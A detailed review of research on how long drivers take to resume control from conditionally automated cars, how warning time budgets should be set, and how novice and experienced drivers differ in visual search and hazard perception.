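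The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply. Holding a device makes a takeover about 26 per cent longer, and having to consider other road users makes it about 20 per cent longer. For the woman in the jam, who reads on a fixed screen and has a van in her mirror, the model gives 2.58 seconds. If she were reading on a phone in her hand, it would give 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds. These are averages for people like her, and she could be much slower.

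The kind of task therefore matters mainly because of how it occupies the hands and eyes. Purely auditory tasks and tasks that loaded the memory had no significant effect in the model. In a related experiment, Zhang found that moving the arms from a task back to the driving position took longer than noticing and understanding the request. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before using that hand to steer, but can simply abandon a text on a mounted screen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where urgent takeovers are possible.

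In an experiment by Körber, Gold and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues review, younger drivers with no other task needed an average of 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic (up to ten vehicles per kilometre in each lane), 3.32 seconds in medium traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less, between 0.14 and 0.38 seconds. Traffic probably slows drivers because they need to look around before they choose a manoeuvre.

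Experience with takeover requests had one of the clearest effects on takeover time, with drivers responding about a second faster to their second request than to their first. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people repeatedly, published averages include many drivers who had practised minutes earlier. An owner who gets a request once every few weeks may have a takeover time closer to that of a first attempt than to the published average.

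Age had no consistent effect across six studies that compared groups with very different average ages, such as 23 and 67 years, or 20 and 70. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers were slower while they were reading, at 4.33 seconds against 3.61 for younger drivers, and another, by Körber and colleagues, that found no significant difference. This is surprising, since people process information more slowly as they age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers compensate by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks. They also recommend measuring years of driving experience separately, because age alone doesn't show what a driver has learned.

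#### Drowsiness and fatigue

Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness from fatigue, which people often confuse. Drowsiness is a strong inclination to sleep, which dulls the senses and slows movement. Fatigue is mental or physical exhaustion, which can come from hard work or from watching an uneventful road for a long time. A driver may be fatigued without being drowsy, but prolonged fatigue can turn into drowsiness.

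The meta-analysis provides little evidence about drowsy or sleeping drivers, because many papers did not record how drowsy their drivers were. In the closest comparison, drivers with their eyes closed were 1.19 seconds slower than alert drivers with no task. But people who close their eyes on instruction are not necessarily sleepy, and a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond to the request at all.

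Fatigue can also make people drive worse after they take over. In a 2019 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that gave drivers five seconds to take over, fatigued drivers braked harder than alert ones, steered along less suitable paths and had a higher risk of crashing. A warning may therefore give a tired driver enough time to touch the controls but not enough to use them well.

### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

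The average of 19.79 seconds at the top of the range appears to come from an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which the car counted down for 60 seconds before handing over, so it may reflect the long countdown rather than slow drivers. In an experiment near the bottom of the range, participants braked as soon as they saw a red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a distinction from the psychologist Heikki Summala's research on braking. Drivers differ both in how quickly they can respond and in how quickly they want to. With stopped cars three seconds ahead, a driver acts as fast as she can. With half a minute, she may first finish a sentence, check her mirrors and adjust her seat, which makes the takeover slower but probably better.

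In *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson (2017) found the same pattern when he reviewed 25 earlier papers. The average warning was 6.37 seconds and the average takeover took 2.96. Takeovers averaged 2.05 seconds with four seconds' warning, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. Eriksson also gives 1.14 seconds for a three-second warning, but only one study in that group reported a takeover time, so that figure is weak evidence.

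Drivers took unusually long to resume control in two experiments in Eriksson's review. In one, they took 6.9 seconds when the automation stopped because of missing lane markings, roadworks or a curve. The car was travelling at only 50 kilometres an hour and would not have crossed the lane markings for about 13 seconds, so the drivers may have felt little urgency. In the other, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds after the automation switched itself off without an advance request to take over. Eriksson suggests they had to work out why the car had changed mode.

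Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, but only up to a point. Wu and colleagues gave drivers time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, and the average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. With 15 seconds instead of 3, drivers took only about one second longer to respond, which left most of the extra time for the manoeuvre. In two other experiments, takeover times were almost unchanged when the budget rose from about four seconds to about seven.

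Published takeover times are hard to interpret without the time budget. A mean of 2.1 seconds from an experiment with a five-second budget shows what drivers did under pressure, but not how long they would take if they could choose. A short mean can also be a warning sign, because hasty drivers brake and steer harshly. Liang, Kästle and colleagues add that hard braking can endanger the vehicles behind. Louw and colleagues advise designers not to aim for short takeover times for their own sake. Zhang and colleagues give the same advice and recommend building cars that detect trouble earlier.

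### Test drivers are not ordinary owners

Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues, who report these data, calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. This mean is near the low end of the range, which suggests that most of the takeovers came from the manufacturers with shorter times.

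These figures almost certainly come from professional test drivers who were watching the road, so they are not evidence that an owner reading an article could take over in little more than a second. Liang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, describes the source as field tests of automated vehicles in California. When such a test has a person at the wheel, California requires that person to be a trained test driver who monitors the car and can take over immediately.

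Liang and colleagues base their warning about simulator times on the gap between this average and the meta-analysis average, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the car from the effect of the driver's job. In the meta-analysis, drivers who had to monitor a Level 2 system were also faster, taking 1.62 seconds in the combined model against 2.15 seconds at higher levels of automation, and simulator quality made no significant difference. Eriksson and Stanton's matched comparison of unhurried takeovers in a simulator and on the road is better evidence on how the setting affects takeover times.

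### From takeover time to time budget

Liang and colleagues express the time budget as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time a designer adds beyond the driver's expected takeover time. It gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the estimate of how quickly she will respond. After an experiment, researchers can calculate the time left by subtracting the measured takeover time from the time budget, but a designer has to choose the buffer before knowing how long a particular driver will take.

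Liang further divides the buffer into a safety buffer and a comfort buffer. The safety buffer covers the evasive manoeuvre, from the driver's first deliberate input until she has finished braking or changing lanes. The comfort buffer is the rest, in which she doesn't need to do anything.

A worked example shows why the average is a poor basis for the sum. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, which is similar to the spread in several published experiments. Suppose also that they follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail of slow responses, as measured takeover times do. The parameters of the bell curve follow from the mean and standard deviation:

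- variance of the logarithms: ln(1 + (1.5 / 3.0)²) = 0.223, so their standard deviation is 0.472
- mean of the logarithms: ln(3.0) − 0.223 / 2 = 0.987
- 95th percentile: e^(0.987 + 1.645 × 0.472) = 5.8 seconds
- 99th percentile: e^(0.987 + 2.326 × 0.472) = 8.1 seconds

At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers 33 metres every second. The next table shows how much of a seven-second time budget, which is common in experiments, would remain if the car held this speed until the driver acted. Distances are rounded to the nearest ten metres.

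| Driver | Takeover time | Distance covered | Left of a 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.7 s | 90 m | 4.3 s |
| Mean | 3.0 s | 100 m | 4.0 s |
| 95th percentile | 5.8 s | 190 m | 1.2 s |
| 99th percentile | 8.1 s | 270 m | none, 1.1 s too late |

The remaining time, or buffer, has to be long enough for the manoeuvre. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in v²/2a metres. At its original speed it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so this is the smallest buffer that lets the driver stop. From 120 kilometres an hour, braking hard at 8 metres per second squared takes about 70 metres and needs a buffer of 2.1 seconds, while braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs 5.6 seconds.

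A designer who allowed 3.0 seconds for the mean takeover and 2.1 seconds for hard braking would set a time budget of 5.1 seconds. In this distribution, 41 per cent of takeovers are slower than the mean, and those drivers would be unable to stop in time, though some could still steer round the obstacle if the next lane was free. The budget would have to be 7.9 seconds for 95 per cent of drivers to be able to stop, and about ten seconds for 99 per cent.

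The 99th percentile of takeover times is 8.1 seconds. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put it at 6.5 seconds, so a designer who assumed one would underestimate how long the slowest drivers need.

The meta-analysis gives two reasons to consider the slowest drivers as well as the average. Across 397 conditions, the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were strongly correlated (0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the gap between the average and the slowest. Zhang and colleagues also stress that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that averages cannot show how common these are, so they decline to recommend a safe time budget. The lognormal figures don't show how common extreme cases are either, because they describe only drivers who respond and assume a tail that few experiments have had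 enough participants to measure.

### How much the recommended budgets can show

Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Each row of the table below is one of these experiments, and the buffer is the recommended budget minus the average takeover time.

| Budgets tested (s) | Recommended (s) | Takeover time (s) | Buffer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
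| 2, 5, 8 | 5 | not reported | – |
| 7 | more than 7 | about 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 5, 7 | 7 or more | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 4, 7 | 7 | about 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4, 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 4, 7 | 7 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 8 or more | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 4.5, 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 (median) | 6.5 |
| 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 10 | about 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 15 | 3.1 | 11.9 |

Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from the ten experiments that reported takeover times. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

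The recommendations are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. In six of the nine experiments that compared several budgets, the researchers recommended the longest one they had tried. The other two experiments tested a single budget, and the researchers recommended that budget or a longer one. If seven seconds works better than four, then four is too short, but nine might be better still. Most of the figures are therefore lower limits, even when a paper presents them as the right amount.

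The average buffer also depends heavily on one experiment, which recommended 15 seconds. Without it, the average falls from 6.0 to 5.3 seconds. Because the calculation uses average takeover times, slower drivers get less than the six-second buffer. In the worked example, a budget of 3.0 + 6.0 = 9.0 seconds leaves 3.2 seconds for a driver at the 95th percentile of takeover time and 0.9 seconds for one at the 99th.

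Only Wan and Wu's experiment tested time budgets far longer than the one it recommended. They tried up to 60 seconds and recommended ten, because safety did not improve significantly with more. This is the best evidence in the list that the benefit levels off, but their aim was a takeover that was both safe and efficient. Yin and Pan asked older people what they preferred, and they chose 45 seconds over 15. The two results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions.

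Speed also matters, because a time budget is a distance divided by the car's current speed. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds too long at 80 kilometres an hour but suitable between 100 and 130. Gold and colleagues made the seven-second budget popular with a 2013 experiment, but they saw low situation awareness in the drivers who had it. Eriksson and Stanton doubted that it would suit most drivers on real roads. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds.

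### The case for adaptive budgets

If some drivers need two seconds to respond and others need six, a single time budget will be wrong for many of them. Liang and colleagues therefore favour adaptive budgets, in which the car predicts how long the driver will take, adds a buffer and times the request accordingly. They expect outcomes to be poor when the budget is shorter than the takeover time, improve as it gets longer, and then decline slowly as the wait becomes inefficient and annoying. This inverted U is a hypothesis that they have not fitted to data.

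Liang tested part of the idea in her thesis, in a Delft simulator with 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. Each took over nine times on a two-lane motorway at 100 kilometres an hour, always seven seconds before reaching two crashed cars. Traffic density was 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. While the car drove itself, they watched a blue box change position. In the harder versions of this task, they also pressed a button when the box returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier.

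No driver crashed with the seven-second time budget, but it suited some situations better than others. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk. The memory task had a smaller effect. It also brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

Liang also reports that safety and comfort were best when the buffer was five to six seconds, with little difference between the two. However, she did not vary the buffer. Every driver had seven seconds, so a buffer of five or six seconds means that the driver took over within one or two. Quick drivers probably faced easier scenes or were better at the task, which could explain their smoother driving even if the buffer had no effect. The seven-second limit also ruled out longer buffers, so the experiment cannot show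 that the benefit stops at six. To find out whether the buffer itself helps, researchers would have to give comparable drivers different buffers.

The drivers' stated preferences are easier to interpret. After each takeover, Liang asked how many seconds they would have liked to add or remove. They generally wanted more than seven, and slower drivers wanted more than quick ones. A straight line fitted the median answers well:

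preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took two seconds would prefer about 7.9 seconds of warning, and one who took five would prefer about 10.4. These preferences reflect comfort and come from drivers who had already managed safely with seven seconds.

From the answers, Liang derived a simple rule for how much warning the car should give. It adds 6.35 seconds to the expected takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule's average error in matching drivers' preferences was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds. But most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might also have done better, and Liang does not report that comparison. The rule also gives some slower drivers less time. A driver expected to take 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, while one expected to take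 3.1 gets only 8.40. The straight line would avoid this jump.

Nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is untested. Liang also limits the idea to takeovers that the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, a construction zone or approaching bad weather. If a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, there is no spare time to allocate, and the car has to act by itself. At 120 kilometres an hour, a ten-second budget means the car has to know about a problem 333 metres ahead. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but an obstacle has to be within range of the sensors or be reported by another vehicle.

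#### Requests that seem too early

The main objection to long budgets is that drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. A driver who looks up at an empty road may go back to her article and may respond more slowly the next time. Huang and Pitts raised this concern in 2022, and Liang and colleagues rely on it for the falling side of their curve. A 2025 experiment they cite gives it some support. Drivers were most satisfied with an interval of seven seconds, and with nine they paid more attention to their non-driving task.

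Two other experiments, on the Chalmers test track and in the Nottingham simulator, found no such harm, and drivers made good use of the longer warnings. However, participants in an experiment expect something to happen and respond to only a few requests. Any harm from false alarms would build up over months of use, and neither study followed drivers for that long. The concern is plausible, but the evidence that four or five seconds is too little is stronger.

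An adaptive budget also makes it harder to assign responsibility for a crash, because it assumes how capable the driver is at that moment. If the car gives her too little time and she crashes, Liang and colleagues note, the system's design may be at fault as well as her driving. If it regularly gives her plenty of time and she ignores a request, the manufacturer may call her negligent, while she may reply that having so much time had made her complacent. They expect such disputes to depend on data recorded in the car, and recommend a standard way to interpret it.

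### How well a car can predict the driver

How well an adaptive budget works depends on how accurately the system predicts takeover time. Researchers have tried to predict it from age, traffic, the type of task, heart rate, sweating and where the driver is looking. One model sorted takeovers into short (under three seconds), medium (three to seven) and long (over seven) with 93 per cent accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show how well a model predicts long takeovers, which are rare but matter most for safety. In the worked example, only about 2 per cent of takeovers last more than seven seconds, so a model could miss all of them and still be 98 per cent accurate.

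Another model predicted average takeover times from published experiments, with a typical error of about half a second. Averages are easier to predict than individual takeovers because the differences between drivers largely cancel out. A third model generally predicted shorter times than drivers took. This is more dangerous than predicting longer times, because a request timed to the prediction would come too late.

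Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, tried to predict individual takeovers, using 479 from the Delft experiment. They had data on 13 driver characteristics, including age, gender, distance driven, trust in the automation and takeover style. They also had each driver's perceived spare capacity, which is how capable drivers felt of doing the task minus how demanding they found it.

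| Information used | Share of variation explained (R²) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics | 1% | 1.00 s |
| Perceived spare capacity | 13% | 0.94 s |
| Both | 14% | 0.94 s |

Even the best model left 86 per cent of the variation unexplained. Its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 1.21 seconds. The explained share implies that predicting the same average time for every takeover would give an error of about 1.31 seconds, so the model's inputs reduced the error by roughly a tenth of a second.

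The paper also reports an R² of 0.96 between spare capacity and takeover time. This describes a line through the average takeover time at each level of spare capacity, so it does not mean that the model can predict 96 per cent of the differences between individual takeovers. On average, people who felt more able to cope took over faster, by about a third of a second for each point on the scale.

The experiment measured spare capacity with a questionnaire that drivers filled in after each takeover, so a driver who had just struggled would probably rate the task as harder. The model would then be partly explaining a slow takeover by the driver's memory of it. A car would need to estimate spare capacity before the request, without asking the driver, and the experiment did not test whether it could.

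Given such errors, most of the protection has to come from the buffer, and tailoring the time budget to each driver has little advantage yet over giving everyone a generous one. Adapting the budget to the situation looks more promising, because the car already measures its speed and can detect traffic, and a cabin camera may be able to detect a phone in the driver's hand. Gold, Happee and Bengler's 2018 model, based on six simulator experiments, supports this. The time budget, traffic density and previous takeovers predicted how long drivers took, while age and the load from non-driving tasks had only minor effects.

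## How novice and experienced drivers look at the road when driving manually

Whether a driver notices a hazard when taking back control depends partly on how they search the road, a habit built up through manual driving. Psychologists have compared the habits of new and experienced drivers for more than fifty years, partly because new drivers crash more often. British police record the factors that contribute to crashes, and in 2017 they cited failure to look properly in 39 per cent of cases, more often than any other factor. Nearly all the comparisons of new and experienced drivers come from people driving manually or viewing films and photographs of roads, so they describe the habits drivers bring to a takeover, not how they look during one.

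### Where the usual account came from

In *Visual Information Seeking of Novice Drivers*, Mourant and Rockwell (1970) concluded from films of new drivers' eye movements that people learn to control a car within a few hours but take many months to learn where to look. In a 1972 study on real roads, they compared six learners with four drivers who had five years' experience. The experienced drivers' fixations varied more from left to right, while the learners' varied more up and down. Results like these led to an account that reviewers repeated for decades, in which novices look closer to the car, search more narrowly and fixate for longer on each point.

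How far ahead counts as close depends on speed. According to Lappi's (2022) review, *Gaze Strategies in Driving*, everyday drivers mostly look at the part of the road they will reach in one to two seconds, which is 14 to 28 metres ahead at 50 kilometres an hour. Their gaze leads their steering by about a second, and they glance at the nearer road only occasionally.

Relying on the nearer road seems to make driving harder. In simulator experiments at Delft, reported in *Eye movements in manual driving* (van Leeuwen, 2019), novices who saw only the near part of the road drove more slowly than novices with a full view, yet they left the road more often and found the drive more demanding. Those who saw only the far part steered more smoothly than those with a full view. Because the display forced these drivers to look near or far, the experiment shows how looking near affects novices but not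 whether they choose to do it.

Researchers have offered two main reasons for the novices' habits. One is that steering still takes their attention, so a new driver who has to check the lane markings has less time and thought for the pavement or the mirrors. Van Leeuwen's data fit this explanation. Over their first 30 minutes in the simulator, 52 novices kept their lane better, moved the wheel less and reported less effort, and their gaze spread out. But they were also getting used to the simulator, and half an hour is much shorter than Mourant and Rockwell's many months.

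The other reason is that novices do not yet know where hazards tend to appear. An experienced driver may glance at the gap between two parked vans even though nothing there stands out, because children have run out of such gaps before. In *Exploring the ability to identify visual search differences*, Konstantopoulos, Chapman and Crundall argue that learners search narrowly partly because they do not know where and when to look, and not simply because they are overloaded. If overload were the only cause, the difference between novice and experienced drivers should largely disappear when they watch a film of a road and do not have to steer.

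### What the pooled studies support

Robbins and Chapman (2019), in *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience*, tested the usual account with a meta-analysis. Of the 235 studies they found, 18 met their criteria, covering 320 experienced and 318 novice drivers. Participants viewed video clips or photographs in nine of these studies and drove in simulators or on real roads in the others. Robbins and Chapman counted learners and anyone with up to three years' driving since passing the test as novices. They based the three-year cutoff on British crash statistics but call it rather arbitrary, since other research found that crash risk falls most steeply in the first six months or the first year.

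Robbins and Chapman compared four measures that should be linked. A driver who takes in each thing faster should need shorter fixations, which leaves time for more of them and for a wider search. Thirteen studies reported enough data to pool for at least one measure. Because the studies recorded spread in degrees, pixels or proportions, Robbins and Chapman expressed each difference in standard deviations. They divided the gap between the two groups' averages by the typical variation between individual drivers. A positive figure in the table means experienced drivers had the higher value.

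| Measure | Studies pooled, of those reporting it | 95% interval | p | 95% interval without learners and specially trained drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal spread of search | 8 of 15 | 0.29 to 2.05 | 0.009 | 0.01 to 2.22 |
| Fixation duration | 8 of 10 | −0.44 to 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.40 to 0.20 |
| Vertical spread of search | 8 of 13 | −0.68 to 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.69 to 0.29 |
| Number of fixations | 5 of 7 | −0.13 to 0.46 | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.54 |

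Only horizontal spread differed reliably, and its interval is very wide, from 0.29 to 2.05 standard deviations. If spread follows a bell curve, the low end means that 61 per cent of experienced drivers search more widely than the average novice, a difference that would be hard to notice in practice. At the high end the figure is 98 per cent, which would almost separate the two groups.

The pooled analysis also leaves out much of the evidence against a difference. Seven studies measured horizontal spread but did not report it in enough detail to include, and six of them found no significant difference. Those six had 121 novice and 118 experienced drivers in total, compared with 143 and 154 in the eight pooled studies. Small studies can easily miss a real difference, so the six null results do not refute the pooled one, but the true difference is probably smaller than the pooled studies suggest.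 The seventh study, Mourant and Rockwell's 1972 experiment, was the only one of the seven whose novices were all learners.

Robbins and Chapman repeated their analysis of horizontal spread without two studies, one that included police pursuit drivers and one that compared driving instructors with learners. The middle of the interval for the difference between novice and experienced drivers barely moved, from 1.17 to about 1.12 standard deviations, although they report that the difference shrank. The lower end fell almost to zero, so the estimate for ordinary drivers is about the same size but much less certain.

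The difference was significant in simulator and road studies (0.02 to 3.36) but not in studies that used films and photographs on smaller screens (−0.26 to 1.55). This is weak evidence that steering overloads novices, because the two kinds of study did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28) and they differ in more than steering. Robbins and Chapman's simulator and road studies also gave drivers a view at least 90 degrees wide. In a simulator experiment by Alberti and colleagues, with 20 drivers in each group, only the experienced drivers used a wider view when looking for hazards. A small screen may therefore hide the difference because it does not show the wider view that experienced drivers use.

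The claim that novices look longer at each point has the weakest support. The interval for the difference in fixation length runs from 20 milliseconds shorter for experienced drivers to 6 milliseconds longer, which is small compared with a typical fixation of 250 to 500 milliseconds. The simulator and road studies, taken alone, did find shorter fixations among experienced drivers, so Robbins and Chapman leave the question open for real roads.

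They also conclude that novices need not necessarily learn to look further down the road, because vertical spread did not differ. This goes beyond their data, because vertical spread measures how much the height of a driver's gaze varies, not how far ahead it falls on average. A novice who stared at a patch ten metres in front of the bonnet would have a small vertical spread but still be looking too close. The pooled measures do not test the oldest part of the account, that novices look nearer the car.

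Many of the 18 studies come from the University of Nottingham, where Robbins and Chapman both worked, and some share participants. For example, the drivers in one road study were a subset of those in a film study. Because Chapman had co-written many of the studies, Robbins and an independent reviewer decided which ones to include. Removing all of Chapman's studies did not change the conclusions, and neither did comparing only novices with at most one year's experience and drivers with at least five years' experience. Only one of the 18 studies justified its sample size, and the smallest compared five novices with five experienced drivers.

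### Matching the search to the road

Where a study gave separate figures for country roads, suburbs and dual carriageways, Robbins and Chapman averaged them. They had to do this to pool the results, but it may hide the most useful thing that experience teaches, which is to adjust scanning to the kind of road. *Self-explaining roads*, a review of how drivers learn what to expect from a road's appearance, cites a comparison by Crundall and Underwood in which experienced drivers did this, while novices tended to scan every road in the same way.

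A simulator study at Porsche's development centre in Weissach suggests that experienced drivers can narrow their visual search as well as widen it to suit the road. *Validating a novel set of driving scenarios and measures* (Verschoor, 2022) tested 16 inexperienced and 13 experienced drivers on bends, straights and stretches where the road narrowed and they had to aim the car through a gap. Both groups' gaze varied less up and down in the narrow stretches than on the straights, but only the experienced drivers also reduced their left-to-right spread by a statistically significant amount. A monitoring system that treated a wider search as better would have rated the experienced drivers lower for this adjustment.

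Experience also changes which things drivers look at. In a film study by Borowsky and colleagues, which *Self-explaining roads* also cites, both novice and experienced drivers fixated on whatever stood out in the scene. Only the experienced drivers looked at things that did not stand out but were crucial for driving. Two drivers could have the same horizontal spread of gaze while one looked at shop signs and the other at side roads.

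### Anticipating hazards

Hazard perception is the skill of spotting that a situation is about to turn dangerous. Researchers usually test it with short films shot from the driver's seat, during which people press a button as soon as they notice a hazard. Hazard perception is one of the few driving skills that researchers have linked to crashes. *The effects of repetitive presentation of specific hazards on eye movements*, by Kahana-Levy, Shavitzky-Golkin and colleagues, cites a study by Horswill and colleagues in which drivers who failed such a test had 25 per cent more of the crashes the study counted, in both the year before the test and the year after. British learners have had to take a hazard perception test since 2002.

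Kahana-Levy and colleagues classify hazards by whether the driver can see the person or vehicle that may cause the trouble, and whether it has started to move into the car's path. A cyclist riding along the pavement is visible but has not yet moved into the car's path, while a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked van is hidden. In earlier experiments that they review, young, inexperienced drivers identified a hazard about as accurately as experienced ones when a visible cue pointed directly to it, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who then stepped into the road. Experienced drivers did better when the danger had not yet developed or was hidden, because the only warning is then something like a parked van or a bend, and the driver has to know what such places can conceal.

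In one experiment, young drivers who watched the same clips repeatedly came to focus more on the visible hazards but not on the hidden ones. Other work suggests that teaching can help. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) found moderate to large improvements across published studies.

In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, people watched driving scenes in a brain scanner and pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Novices took 3.58 seconds on average to respond, compared with 1.32 seconds for experienced drivers. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 31 metres in the extra time. However, the participants weren't driving, and their response times included both seeing the hazard and deciding that it mattered. Novices may see a hazard as early as experienced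 drivers but take longer to decide that it matters.

Eye tracking can only partly separate what drivers see from how they judge it. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Did you look at the moose*, say that where a driver looks is a poor indicator of awareness, as the photograph test in Delft also suggested. Peripheral vision lets drivers notice hazards without looking straight at them, but experience does not remove its limits. Crundall and colleagues found in 2002 that a hazard in the centre of view made both novice and experienced drivers worse at spotting targets at the edge.

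### Separating experience from age, mileage and training

Most novices are young, so comparing them with experienced drivers usually also means comparing age groups. Kahana-Levy and colleagues recruited inexperienced drivers aged 17 or 18 from high schools and experienced drivers aged 23 to 40 from universities. Any difference between the groups could come from teenagers' judgement or appetite for risk as well as from driving experience. In many of the studies that Robbins and Chapman pooled, researchers recruited novices at driving test centres and experienced drivers through newspaper advertisements, which adds further differences between the groups.

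Crash records suggest that both age and experience affect crash risk. British drivers aged 17 to 25 were involved in 18 per cent of reported crashes while driving 5 per cent of the miles. Robbins and Chapman cite reviews of North American research, which found that crash rates fall with experience, whatever age people start driving.

Driving experience is hard to measure. Many people cannot accurately report how far they have driven, and those who drive most have more opportunities to crash, so high mileage can look like a cause of crashes. Most researchers therefore count the years since the driver got a licence, but this treats a daily commuter as no more experienced than someone who passed the test in the same year and has barely driven since.

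A better design separates age from experience by including young experienced drivers. *Visual information search in simulated junction negotiation* (Scott, Hall and colleagues, 2013) compared young novices, young experienced drivers and older experienced drivers. According to *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023), the young experienced drivers spread their gaze more evenly than the two groups at higher risk of crashing. The two young groups were similar in age, so the difference between them is more likely to come from experience. The older group's less even gaze suggests that visual search changes with age even in drivers with long experience.

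Age may affect vertical gaze more than horizontal gaze. In *Pilot Study on Gaze Characteristics of Older Drivers While Watching Driving Movies*, older people with nearly 50 years of driving experience searched as widely from side to side as middle-aged drivers, but the height of their gaze differed. Both groups were highly experienced, so experience probably doesn't explain the difference in height. The similarity in horizontal search is weaker evidence, because a pilot study can easily miss a difference.

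### Later evidence that experienced drivers look around less

The largest recent study points the other way from the meta-analysis. Arutyunova, Burashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, recorded 380 drivers in a simulator and another 241 on city streets in Armenia and California. They work for Harman, which makes in-car electronics, and hope to use the results in driver monitoring. Instead of the spread of search they calculated entropy, a measure of unpredictability. They divided the field of view into small cells and worked out the proportion p of fixations that fell in each cell over ten seconds:

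stationary gaze entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

A driver who splits her fixations equally between two cells scores 1 bit, and one who splits them equally between four scores 2 bits. A second measure, transition entropy, reflects how hard it is to predict which cell a driver will look at next from the current one.

Drivers with more years of experience had lower stationary entropy, meaning they spread their gaze over less of the scene, and they made smaller eye movements. But their transition entropy was higher, so the order in which they looked at things was less predictable. Arutyunova and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers learn which parts of the scene they can ignore and check the other parts in a less fixed order.

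The effects are small. On the road, the correlations with years of driving were between 0.13 and 0.17 in each country, so experience accounts for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation between drivers. To separate experience from age, the researchers also compared drivers of similar age who had held a licence for at most seven years or at least 13. Stationary entropy was again lower in the more experienced group, both in the simulator and on the road. Transition entropy was higher only on the road. Each group had between 20 and 37 drivers, and people who learn to drive late may differ from early starters in other ways.

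The Harman study may conflict with Robbins and Chapman partly because of who took part. Everyone in it had held a licence for at least a year, and half had held one for 20 years or more, so it provides little evidence about the first months, when the meta-analysis suggests that drivers search narrowly. Drivers' search might widen in the early years and then narrow as they learn what to ignore, but no study here followed the same people long enough to show this.

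The choice of measure may also be part of the explanation. A driver who looks only at her left and right mirrors has a very wide horizontal spread but low entropy, because she uses two cells. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the experienced drivers' eye movements were also shorter. Entropy studies also disagree with one another. Arutyunova and colleagues cite work by Chung and colleagues in which experienced drivers scored higher on both kinds of entropy and moved their gaze more often between the side mirrors and the surrounding traffic, while novices looked longer at the dashboard and the navigation screen.

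*Eyes on the Road* (2026) examines motorised two-wheeler riders in urban India, whose view and task differ from a car driver's. Experience mainly changed the timing of their attention and had less effect on the total. Novices kept their central vision occupied for longer unbroken stretches, while experienced riders interrupted these stretches more often. Averages over a whole drive, such as mean fixation duration, can miss this pattern. The effects were modest here too.

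### What distinguishes expert drivers

Police drivers and driving instructors are explicitly trained in observation, which makes them good subjects for studying expert visual search, but there is little evidence on them. Crundall and colleagues' 2003 film study included 16 police pursuit drivers, and Konstantopoulos and colleagues compared ten instructors with 11 learners in a simulator. The instructors had an average of 34 years' experience and the learners had no licence, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of training, experience and age.

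Van Leeuwen compared racing drivers with ordinary drivers in a racing simulator. The racing drivers set faster laps, worked the controls more and followed better lines through the corners. They did no better on general tests of perception and motor skill, so their advantage seems specific to driving. In corners, the ordinary drivers looked fairly consistently at the tangent point, where the line of sight just touches the inside edge of the bend, while the racing drivers moved their gaze between that point and the track far ahead.

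Verschoor's study in Weissach used two expert drivers as a benchmark. Like van Leeuwen's racing drivers, they drove faster than the others and took more of a racing line, and their left-to-right gaze varied more from one curve to the next. But they worked the controls less than the others, whereas van Leeuwen's racing drivers worked them more, and two drivers are too few to settle which is typical of experts. The 13 experienced drivers did not differ significantly from the 16 inexperienced ones on any measure of car control, though they drove faster and braked more abruptly before bends. Verschoor's explanation is that drivers set their own pace, and the better ones use up their spare skill by going faster.

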